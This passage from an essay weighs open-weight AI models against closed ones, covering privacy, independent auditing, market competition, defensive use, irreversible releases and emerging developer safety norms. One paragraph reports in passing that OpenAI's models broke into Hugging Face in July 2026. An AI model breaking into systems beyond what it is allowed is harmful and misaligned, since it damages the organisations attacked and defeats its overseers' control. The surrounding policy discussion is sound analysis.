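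Most open-weight models are not dangerous enough to do the harm that much of the argument so far assumes, and they bring benefits that closed models cannot fully match. AISI lists several. An organisation can run a model on its own computers without sending private data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on a version that nobody can change or discontinue. Researchers can examine the weights directly, which some kinds of safety research require.

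This access also makes it easier to check a developer's claims. If a company announces that it has removed a model's hacking abilities, anyone with the right skills and equipment can download the model and test it. With a closed model, outsiders have to accept the developer's conditions for access, and the company can change the model after they finish. But publishing a model also makes the consequences of a dangerous release impossible to reverse.

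Open weights give people an alternative, which weakens enforcement but also protects them from whoever does the enforcing and limits the power of the largest companies. If a hospital depends on a single closed AI service and the owner triples the price, the hospital has to pay. If the hospital could switch to an open model that is six months behind, the owner would have to charge less, just as the mafioso in Dixit's model had to charge less when traders could move to another town. A government worried about dependence on a foreign supplier has a similar reason to want open models.

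Open models can help defenders too. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that a system that stops one attack can help to stop millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thought this overstated, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can. Both could be right about different defenders, because most hospitals lack engineers like Hugging Face's, who could put a new model to work in a crisis.

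DeepSeek still argues that openness supports research, innovation and society's ability to defend itself, and its policy aims to preserve those benefits while holding back the riskiest weights. This position is more plausible than a rule for or against all open models, because a model that trails the frontier can still offer privacy, adaptability and lower prices, while the worst dangers come from new capabilities that defenders have not yet prepared for. A developer could sell access to its best model for six months and then publish the weights if tests showed that the danger had passed. The tests would be necessary because some dangers do not fade with time.

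Governments may find a total ban on publishing weights hard to enforce. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement one and what it would mean for countries that want control over their own technology. A domestic ban would not remove copies already in circulation or stop foreign developers from publishing more.

Open-weight developers are beginning to form their own norms, including testing a model without its online safeguards, warning affected organisations before release and leaving dangerous material out of training. Xiaojian Li, the founder of a Chinese AI safety company, told Bloomberg that removing material on offensive hacking strikes a good balance between cost and effectiveness but cannot eliminate the risk. Some developers attach licences that restrict how people may use a model. These can influence companies that fear lawsuits but will not deter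 criminals who hide their identities.

It is too early to know whether developers will enforce these norms on each other. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risks of frontier models reportedly did not cover open ones, so American developers face little formal pressure on open models either. Informal enforcement has one advantage here, because outsiders can inspect every published model. If Moonshot or Google released one that failed basic safety tests, independent researchers could show it within days. Other developers could then refuse to build on the model and hosting companies could refuse to offer it, so its developer would lose influence and some business. They could do this without waiting for a government to act, but they would have to give up a model that their customers may want.
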